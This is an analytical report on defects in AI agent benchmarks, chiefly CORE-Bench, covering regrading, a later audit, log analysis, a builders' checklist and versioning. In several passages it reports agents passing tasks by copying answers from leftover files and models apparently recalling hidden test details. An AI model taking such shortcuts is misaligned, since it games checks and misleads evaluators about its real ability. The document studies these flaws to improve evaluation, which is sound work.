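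In that announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the builders describe checking Opus 4.5's answers by hand. They re-marked eight tasks as correct and removed one more, the task whose dataset had disappeared from the web. They attributed the two remaining failures to package conflicts and to picking out the wrong results. The new score was 95%.

These figures do not fully agree. A score of 78% on 45 tasks means 35 passes and 10 failures. If two failures were upheld and a third was on the removed task, only seven were left to reverse, not eight. The leaderboard's 95.5% fits seven reversals, since 35 plus seven is 42 passes out of 44. Eight reversals would also give 42 if the original grader had passed Opus 4.5 on the removed task (35 − 1 + 8), but then the agent would have found the answer to a task that the builders call impossible. The builders may instead have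 counted the removed task among the eight. Either way, only two failures were upheld, so defects account for the other eight.

Defective tasks made up a much smaller share of failures in 2024 than in December 2025, when eight of the ten failures led to the discovery of a defect. GPT-4o failed about 35 tasks in an average run in 2024, and at most a quarter of those failures could have been on the nine tasks that the builders later regraded or removed. Even on those nine, a failed installation may have stopped the agent. Anyone reading the 35 logs to find errors in the benchmark would have spent most of the time on failed installations.

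Changing the scaffold made the defects easier to find, even though the model stayed the same. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 had failed 26 tasks, so the nine defective ones could account for at most 35% of its failures. If Carlini had not tried another scaffold, the builders might have kept mistaking the defects for limits of the model.

### What the scaffold added and what the corrections added

Most of Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% came from moving it from CORE-Agent to Claude Code, not from repairing the benchmark. With the original tasks and grader, it solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code, a gain of about 36 percentage points. The corrections added 17 points by the announcement's rounded figures, or 17.7 by the leaderboard's. If seven failing grades were reversed, the reversals account for 15.6 of the 17.7 points, and dropping the impossible task from the total accounts for the other 2.1.

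The builders corrected the score of only this run, and the other leaderboard entries still have the original grader's marks. Comparing the corrected 95% with Opus 4.1's 51% is therefore unfair, since some of that model's failures may also have been correct work. The fair comparison is between the run's uncorrected 78% and 51%, although those two runs differ in scaffold as well as model.

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but lowered Opus 4.1's by 9 points. The benchmark's builders were unsure why the effect varied and offered two guesses. Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might have hindered stronger ones. Later results count against the second guess, because Opus 4.6, a still stronger model, solved every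 task in the repaired benchmark with CORE-Agent.

To find out why results differed between scaffolds, Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs of ten later runs, in which three models attempted the repaired tasks in several scaffolds. When the paper's code crashed, some agents diagnosed and fixed the problem, while others gave up on the code and wrote their own version. The fixes led to a correct answer 95% of the time and the rewrites 68%. The figures were almost the same (96% and 68%) on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests that the gap didn't arise because agents rewrote the code mainly on harder tasks. Agents in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, used direct fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% for agents in CORE-Agent. This explains some of the difference between scaffolds, but not why that difference varies so much from model to model.

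Even a new version of the same scaffold can change a score. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the repaired benchmark was about 40% higher with Codex CLI 0.122 than with version 0.130. With the newer version, it ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

### The June 2026 audit

The December corrections changed failures to passes, not passes to failures. People who submit agents have good reason to dispute a wrongly failed task but little reason to report a wrongly passed one, and the builders were rechecking answers that the grader had rejected. Rechecking rejected answers does not reveal shortcuts, because an agent that uses one passes.

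For their audit, published in June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues also examined the logs of passing runs. Of the 15 tasks with errors, one had a wrong stored answer, three had an unclear or mistaken question, and seven had a grading fault. The other four were unsolvable because data or packages were no longer available or the result changed from run to run. Twenty tasks had shortcuts, including four of the 15 with errors, so 31 of the 45 tasks were faulty.

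Answers end up in repositories because researchers often leave behind a table from an earlier run, or a notebook (a document that mixes code with its output) that still displays its results. These files can also mislead an agent. In a later test, GPT-5.4 failed to find the script for a task about heart measurements because the script was one folder deeper than the agent had searched. It then used an old notebook that someone had run on a different dataset, copied the name of a patient group from the text, and got the answer wrong.

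An agent that only looked for answers included in the task materials might have solved as many as 20 of the 45 tasks, or 44%. That is twice the best score of 2024 and slightly more than Opus 4.5 scored with CORE-Agent. The true figure would be lower, because in some tasks the materials revealed only one of several answers, and four of the 20 tasks had other errors.

The audit therefore casts some doubt on the 95% score. Opus 4.5 failed only two of the 44 tasks counted in that score, so at least 17 of its 42 passes were on tasks with a shortcut. It may or may not have taken those shortcuts.

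Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of the 31 faulty tasks and edited the other 15. Most of the edits changed or dropped a question, corrected a stored answer or relaxed the grader. They then added ten new tasks, chosen from 27 they had written for a competition called AgentBeats, to make the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1. Only 14 of the 39 come unchanged from the original. Medical tasks rose from 13 of 45 to 16 of 39, while computer science fell from 18 to 13 and social science from 14 to 10. The edits can also change a task's difficulty in either direction, since dropping a question makes it easier and removing a shortcut makes it harder. Because v1.1 is a different test, its scores shouldn't go on the same graph as the old ones without a warning.

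### Scores on the repaired benchmark

CORE-Bench remained easy for the top agents after the repairs. Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks, and five runs of Codex CLI tied for second place with 38 (97.4%). One run used GPT-5.3-Codex, and the other four used GPT-5.4 with different settings.

Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the combination that had prompted the announcement, solved 35 of the 39 tasks (89.7%, with a 95% range of 76% to 96%). Its score was 6 points lower than in December, a drop well within the uncertainty of a single run of this size. If many of its December passes had relied on shortcuts, removing the shortcuts should have lowered its score much more. So the agent could probably do most of the work that its earlier score implied. The evidence would be better if Nadgir and colleagues had reported results for the edited tasks separately from the new ones.

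Some of the missing points may be due to a time limit. Agents in Claude Code had 45 minutes for each task, and five of the seven failures by Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in that scaffold were timeouts. In one of them, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right value when the time ran out. The benchmark accepts papers whose code takes almost 45 minutes to run, which could leave an agent no time to install the software or write down the answer. However, agents can often save time by running only part of the code, and three of the five timeouts came from repeated failed repairs, while the other two came from slow processes. CORE-Agent had five hours per task, so the comparison between the two scaffolds is uneven.

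This may be one reason the gap between them shrank. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had led CORE-Agent by 16 tasks out of 45 in December, but on v1.1 it led by three out of 39. Repairs to the tasks can't explain all of CORE-Agent's improvement. Even if it had wrongly failed all 15 of the tasks with errors, crediting it with them would have raised its December total from 19 to 34, or 76%, which is still below the 82% it scored on v1.1. The new tasks, the dropped questions and different scaffold settings probably also contributed.

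A few grading problems may also have remained. Nadgir and colleagues sorted the 56 failures in the ten runs by cause and attributed two to precision or rounding and one to the format of the answer. In the largest group, 18 failures, the agent calculated the wrong quantity. Another 17 were timeouts.

### Tasks from other fields

Along with CORE-Bench, its developers prepared a private set of tasks from other papers, to be opened once an agent passed 80%. Nadgir and colleagues built CORE-Bench OOD from 30 tasks that may well be that set, since they date from the same time. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning that the tasks differ in kind from those used to develop the agents. Most come from engineering and physics, with a few from economics and computer science.

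These tasks turned out to be about as faulty as the originals. After reading the logs of three agents, Nadgir and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 tasks and edited eight. That is two-thirds of the set, compared with 31 of 45 (69%) for the original benchmark, which makes it unlikely that the original tasks were unusually faulty by chance. Six added tasks brought the set to 24.

Nadgir and colleagues then ran 12 versions of Codex CLI on the 24 tasks, examined the failures and found more errors. They removed another five tasks and regraded one, leaving 19. About a fifth of the tasks that had passed an audit with strong agents still had faults serious enough for removal. They accept that reading logs does not catch every error, and they plan to keep correcting both sets.

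On the final 19 tasks, the 12 agents scored between 84% and 100%. Only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the latter at its highest reasoning setting, got full marks. Each task is worth more than 5 percentage points, so the agents' ranking means little. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2 by one task on v1.1 but lost to it by two on the final 19.

The pruning probably made these scores somewhat too high. In the second round, Nadgir and colleagues looked for errors only in tasks that agents had failed, then reported results for the same 12 runs. An agent that passed 17 of the 24 tasks and failed all five of the removed ones would have gone from 71% to 89%. That increase is correct if all five tasks were broken. But if a reviewer mistook a hard task for a broken one, removing it raised the scores of the agents that had failed it, and the team did no equivalent check of passes that could have lowered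 them. Running new agents on the 19 tasks would avoid part of this problem.

### Which errors the builders could have found in 2024

In the December announcement, the builders argued that many of the bugs were hard to anticipate before strong agents attempted the tasks. This is true of some of the defects but doubtful for others. Nadgir and colleagues say that anticipating all of the bugs was intractable, which is hard to dispute because no check finds every error.

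The argument that it took capable agents to expose the errors is most convincing for tasks that an agent can solve by a route the builders never took. The builders ran each script from beginning to end in its original software, so they would not have noticed that one answer changes under a newer version of Python, or that another changes if the agent runs only the last part of the script. Weak agents would not have exposed these errors either, since few got that far. The plot whose top line varied is a similar case, since the builders had run the script three times and had no reason to run it again until capable agents failed the task.

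A second person could have found other errors just by answering the questions. The questions are the same at all three levels of difficulty, and the easy level includes the output of a finished run, so in 2024 someone who had not seen the stored answers could have answered every question from that output. The 45 test papers have about 90 questions in total, so at five minutes per question this would have taken a working day. The second person would almost certainly have exposed the wrong axis value, and might well have noticed the unclear test dataset or the accuracy that appears in two forms. The check would have missed some ambiguous questions, because when a question has two natural readings, two people will choose the same one about half the time.

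The agents of 2024 could also have helped expose the defects. At the easy level, where GPT-4o didn't have to install anything, it solved 60% of the tasks, which left 18 failures to read. Siegel and colleagues studied failures at this level and concluded that agents often took their answer from the wrong figure. That was no doubt true in most cases, since GPT-4o answered only 59% of the questions about figures correctly. But an agent that picks the wrong figure looks much the same as one that picks a reasonable figure for an ambiguous question, so the defects were easy to miss among so many real mistakes, even when agents reached them.

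The builders could have foreseen, without running an agent, that the benchmark would reject numbers that differed in the last decimal place. Programmers learn early not to test such numbers for exact equality, and the builders could have added a small tolerance from the start. The dead link may still have worked in 2024, but rerunning the code once a year on a fresh machine would have caught the failure, also without an agent.

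Siegel and colleagues had considered that agents might guess answers, but they seem to have given less thought to agents finding answers in leftover files. Before release, a program could have searched each repository for the stored answers. It would have found a number in a table or a text file, though probably not a value inside an image or one that an agent gets by counting rows. Nadgir and colleagues attribute the late discovery to early agents not getting far enough to exploit shortcuts. GPT-4o solved only about ten tasks per run when up to 20 had their answers within reach, so early agents did seldom use the shortcuts. But an agent that was stuck installing packages could still have opened an old file, which requires none, so early agents may just have been poor at searching.

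The builders mention a fault in another benchmark, TauBench, which tests agents on customer service and had counted empty responses as successes. Finding this fault did not require a capable agent, because a program that submits nothing would have exposed it on the first day.

A careful check in 2024 would also have changed the scores too little to overturn the conclusion that agents were bad at reproducing papers. Eleven of the 15 tasks with errors were solvable once corrected. If GPT-4o had passed those 11 at the same rate as the other tasks, repairing them would have given it about two more passes and raised its score from 21% to roughly 27% at most.

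## How defects are found and repaired

Nadgir and colleagues found CORE-Bench's defects through log analysis, which means reading the record of an agent's run to see how it reached its answer. The log contains the agent's messages, the commands it ran and their output. A reader can tell whether the agent computed an accuracy or copied the same number from an old file, while the grader passes both. Reading the logs takes time, because every agent produces one for every task, and one log in the study has 262 messages.

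### Sorting the runs

To speed this up, they used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. A person writes a rubric describing a kind of behaviour, and a language model flags the logs that fit it. In failed runs, the model looked for agents that had solved the intended task from start to finish and given a defensible answer. In passed runs, it looked for agents that had not reproduced the paper properly or had done the wrong final calculation. In all runs, it looked for answers that an agent could read from an existing file or get from one by a trivial step such as counting rows. People then read every flagged log and the logs of all failed runs.

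For each task, Nadgir and colleagues compared the original grade with two judgements about the run. They judged the process sound if the agent had reproduced the paper's code as the task intended, and the computation sound if the agent had correctly calculated its final answer from its own results. They decided what to do with the task based on the combination of the grade and the two judgements.

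| Grade | Process | Computation | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Sound | Sound | The agent did the work | None |
| Pass | Sound | Unsound | The agent ran the code but took its answer from an old file | Remove |
| Pass | Unsound | Sound | The agent ran only the code it needed | None |
| Pass | Unsound | Unsound | The agent guessed or copied the answer | Remove |
| Fail | Sound | Sound | The question, stored answer or grader is wrong | Edit |
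| Fail | Sound | Unsound | The agent miscalculated | None |
| Fail | Unsound | Sound | The agent misreported its answer | None |
| Fail | Unsound | Unsound | The agent did not solve the task | None |
| Fail | Impossible | Impossible | Necessary data or software is unavailable | Remove |

One row of this table could cause a defective task to be misclassified as an agent error. An agent might run only the code it needs, compute 0.4929241 and fail because the stored answer is 0.493. Its process is unsound by this definition but its computation is sound, so the failure would be classified as misreporting by the agent. Nadgir and colleagues would have accepted the same process if the grader had passed the run. They probably caught such cases because people read all the failures, but a team that applied the table mechanically would miss them.

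The builders did not always remove a task with a shortcut, although the table prescribes removal. Twenty tasks had shortcuts and the builders removed only 16 tasks in total, so at least four of the 20 were kept in edited form. Since a task can have several questions, the builders can drop the question whose answer is in an old file and keep the rest.

Another option is to keep the task and penalize runs that break the rules, as Starace and colleagues did when they gave a score of zero to runs that had used forbidden websites. This preserves tasks that an agent can do within the rules, but someone has to examine the logs of every new agent. Removing a task shrinks the benchmark but makes the automatic grades of later agents more trustworthy.

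### What log analysis misses

Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not exhaustive. A rubric can only catch behaviour that someone thought to describe. The language model also makes mistakes, and these matter more for passes than for failures because people read only the passes it flagged. If it flagged four out of five tasks with shortcuts, about five would remain undiscovered in addition to the 20 they found.

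Some defects appear only in certain runs. If an agent has a 20% chance of using a particular shortcut, three runs have a 49% chance of revealing it. This is partly why a task set can pass one audit and still contain defects that the next group of agents exposes, as happened with CORE-Bench OOD.

It is also hard to tell from a log whether a model worked something out or remembered it from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes 31 programming tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though the company considered them almost impossible. In one, hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the software version that introduced it. A few impossible tasks can therefore help detect memorised answers, as long as they don't count towards the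 score.

### Rechecking only the failures

The choice of which logs to read can bias the corrections. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, four of them through shortcuts, and fails 20, four of them despite correct work. The errors cancel out, so 80 is the correct score. A team that rechecks only the failures will fix the four wrong failures but miss the four wrong passes, which raises the score to 84. Reviewers' mistakes can't bring the score below the original 80, but they can inflate it further. If the reviewers also accept two of the 16 genuine failures, the score rises to 86.

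The December 2025 regrading of CORE-Bench had this bias because the builders examined failures, which left most of the passes unexamined until the June 2026 audit. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they concluded that automatic grading had worked for up to 80% of the benchmark and that the last 20% needed checking by hand.

People can read every pass on a benchmark with a few dozen tasks, or a random sample of passes on a larger one. If 20 randomly chosen passes are all genuine, the share of undeserved passes is probably below 14%, because at 14% there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample.

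Salunkhe and colleagues had people check both passes and failures. Three graders divided up the 396 RECLAIM runs that had started and marked them without seeing the language model's scores. Comparing the graders' verdicts on whether each run had succeeded with the model's gave an F1 score of 0.82. F1 is twice the number of runs that both passed, divided by the total number of passes from both. The model passed 73 runs. If the graders also passed 73, they and the model agreed on about 60, and each passed about 13 that the other failed. Both would then give the same overall success rate, but nearly a fifth of the passes from each would be in dispute. Only one person marked each run, so it is not clear how often two people would have disagreed.

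Audits of other benchmarks sampled tasks differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had serious flaws. That is at least 16% of the full set, but the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set with 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, only the 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter got a closer review. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the full set was broken, including tasks whose tests pass incomplete work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited every task, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable.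 The research institute Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals in June, which together affected 42% of the problems.

### A checklist for builders

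Builders can look for many of these faults before release. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled a checklist from earlier bug reports, their own experience and a study of 17 widely used benchmarks. It covers task validity, outcome validity and how builders report results. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, so a dead link violates it. Outcome validity means the grader passes the agent if and only if the agent has completed the task. A grader that rejects a correctly rounded number violates this requirement.

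Several of its items correspond to defects in CORE-Bench.

| Recommendation | Defect in CORE-Bench |
|---|---|
| State the correct versions of tools and packages | The value read from a curve depends on the version of Python |
| Freeze the environment at release and avoid live websites | A dataset's web address no longer works |
| Keep agents away from the ground truth | Old tables and notebooks contain the answers |
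| Verify the stored answers | The lowest value on an axis is stored as the highest |
| Accept equivalent ways of expressing an answer | A group has one name in the data and another in the figure |

Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents consistently fail an easy task, it may be impossible. If they succeed only on difficult tasks, those tasks may have shortcuts.

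Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. All ten had shortcomings in reporting results. On the airline tasks of TauBench, a program that returned empty responses passed 38% of the time, more often than an agent based on GPT-4o. For CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, changes based on the checklist reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

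Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping agents away from the ground truth, which is difficult in a replication benchmark when the published paper contains it. They also suggest an "oracle solver", a program that is supposed to solve every task and so show that the set-up works. For CORE-Bench, this could be the original code. Running it would expose missing data and broken packages, but not a grader that rejects other correct methods, because the solver always uses the builders' own method.

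A checklist also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will notice every fault. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. The later audit found flaws in at least 82 of those. Kapoor helped build CORE-Bench and co-wrote the checklist, which appeared in July 2025. About five months later, Carlini disputed CORE-Bench's grades.

More recent builders have used the checklist to assess their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published results. Its builders made each task's software environment from a reproduction of the published baseline that people had verified. They also closed shortcuts that a trial on raw repositories had exposed. A separate agent now computes the scores on test data that the agent being tested cannot see. The builders name the lack of a comparison with human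 researchers as their main gap. Their self-assessment is weaker evidence than an outside audit, but it gives an auditor specific claims to check.

### Which papers to include

Builders also have to decide what to do about papers whose results may be unrecoverable. Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose code they had rerun successfully, which makes it more likely that an agent's failure on CORE-Bench is due to the agent rather than the task. For an agent that solves 80% of sound tasks, unrecoverable results would account for 21% of failures if they made up 5% of the benchmark, and 77% if they made up 40%.

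CORE-Bench excluded irreproducible papers on the grounds that there was no need to include them. Its papers are therefore unrepresentative, and its results would give too optimistic an estimate of how often an agent could check a newly published paper.

RECLAIM uses papers largely as their authors released them. A random sample of the literature would have included few papers without code, so RECLAIM balances its three tiers and reports the share of NeurIPS papers that falls in each. In a sample of 1,000 NeurIPS papers, its classifier could fully verify the materials of 687. Of these, 33% belonged in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The rest were not empirical or had materials that agents could not access.

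Weighting an agent's success rate in each tier by these shares gives an estimate of its success rate across the conference. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose rates in the three tiers are 41%, 27% and 12%, the estimate is about 30%, compared with 27% on the balanced benchmark.

Even this estimate describes a selected group of papers. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded experiments that needed more than 96 GPU-hours, favoured those that needed less compute among the rest, and replaced papers that had inaccessible materials or needed a paid service. They did not select papers by whether anyone could recover the result, which makes the sample more realistic than CORE-Bench's but leaves the highest achievable score unknown. If the best agent recovers 41% of the Run results, the maximum could be 95% or 60%.

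#### Making "does not replicate" a correct answer

A third policy is to include results that fail to replicate and give agents credit for recognising them. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) does this with 39 claims from social and behavioural science. Human teams had already tested each claim on new data as part of SCORE, a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Before testing, the teams wrote down what would count as success, such as a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty claims met their criteria and 19 did not. The agent has to reach the same verdict as the human team.

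A published result that fails on new data is therefore a usable task, not a defective one. The main danger is that an agent can reach the right verdict from a faulty analysis. Suppose an agent analyses the data correctly 60% of the time and, whenever its analysis goes wrong, concludes that the claim does not replicate. It would be right about 12 of the 20 claims that replicated and all 19 that did not, for a score of 31 out of 39, or 79%.

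Nguyen and colleagues reduce this danger by grading the steps as well as the verdict. Only 39 of the benchmark's 3,128 graded items are final verdicts. The others cover what the agent extracts from the paper, how it plans and runs the analysis, and how it interprets the results. An agent that reaches the right verdict after a botched analysis would lose credit on many of these items.

The human verdict can also be a poor guide to whether the original claim is true. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five. This matters less for grading the analysis, because Nguyen and colleagues give the agents prepared data and ask whether those data meet the stated criteria. Even so, two reasonable analyses can fall on opposite sides of a threshold for statistical significance.

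Machine learning has no comparable collection of verdicts from human teams. To build one, people would have to attempt each experiment carefully enough to rule out their own mistakes. Otherwise the benchmark would record a failed attempt as proof that the paper was wrong, and an agent that reproduced the result would lose the point. Nguyen and colleagues also had to limit themselves to claims that could be tested with a single numerical check and that had the necessary data and documentation available.

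### Correcting and versioning a benchmark

After builders correct a released benchmark, its new scores are not directly comparable with its old ones. Suppose one agent scored 50% before the repairs and a newer agent scores 70% afterwards. If the repairs alone would have raised the first agent's score to 60%, they account for half of the apparent progress.

Builders can sometimes correct older agents' scores by regrading saved answers, but not if they have rewritten the question or changed the materials. If they drop a question, they can recalculate the task's grade from the remaining questions. CORE-Bench v1.1 kept 29 of the original tasks and added ten. Regrading could cover many of the tasks it kept, but older agents would need new runs on the added ones.

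Repeating old runs is not always possible, because companies withdraw models and scaffolds change. A task's difficulty can also change even if nobody edits the task. CORE-Bench gives the example of websites that add CAPTCHAs. A fair comparison therefore requires running both agents under the same conditions, or at least recording the versions and dates.

After its large FrontierMath correction, Epoch AI gave the repaired set a new version number. The previous set remains available in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which has its own changelog. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements, Epoch also added scores on the new version for some notable models. Scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, as one would expect if the errors had affected most models about equally.

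### Retiring it or keeping it for other measurements

Some organizations stop using a defective benchmark instead of correcting it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after its second audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

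This episode is a good argument against replacing a benchmark just because defects have been found in it, since the replacement has defects too and fewer people have looked for them. Retiring a benchmark makes more sense when models have learned the answers in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Correcting the tests would not remove those answers from the models, and publishing the corrections could add to what future models learn in training. Replacing the papers every year, as planned for RECLAIM, reduces this problem, but each new set needs its own audit.

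Nadgir and colleagues argue that a benchmark can remain useful after accuracy stops distinguishing the top agents. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both solved 38 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. To measure reliability, the researchers ran five agents five more times each and had them state their confidence after every task. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. None was clearly better than chance at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones, but there were few failures to test this on.

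Defects can also distort measurements of cost and reliability. An agent that copies an answer from an old file will look cheaper than one that runs the experiment. If the correct label in a plot changes from run to run and matches the stored answer 70% of the time, two correct runs have only a 58% chance of getting the same grade, so an agent that does the task properly every time would look unreliable.
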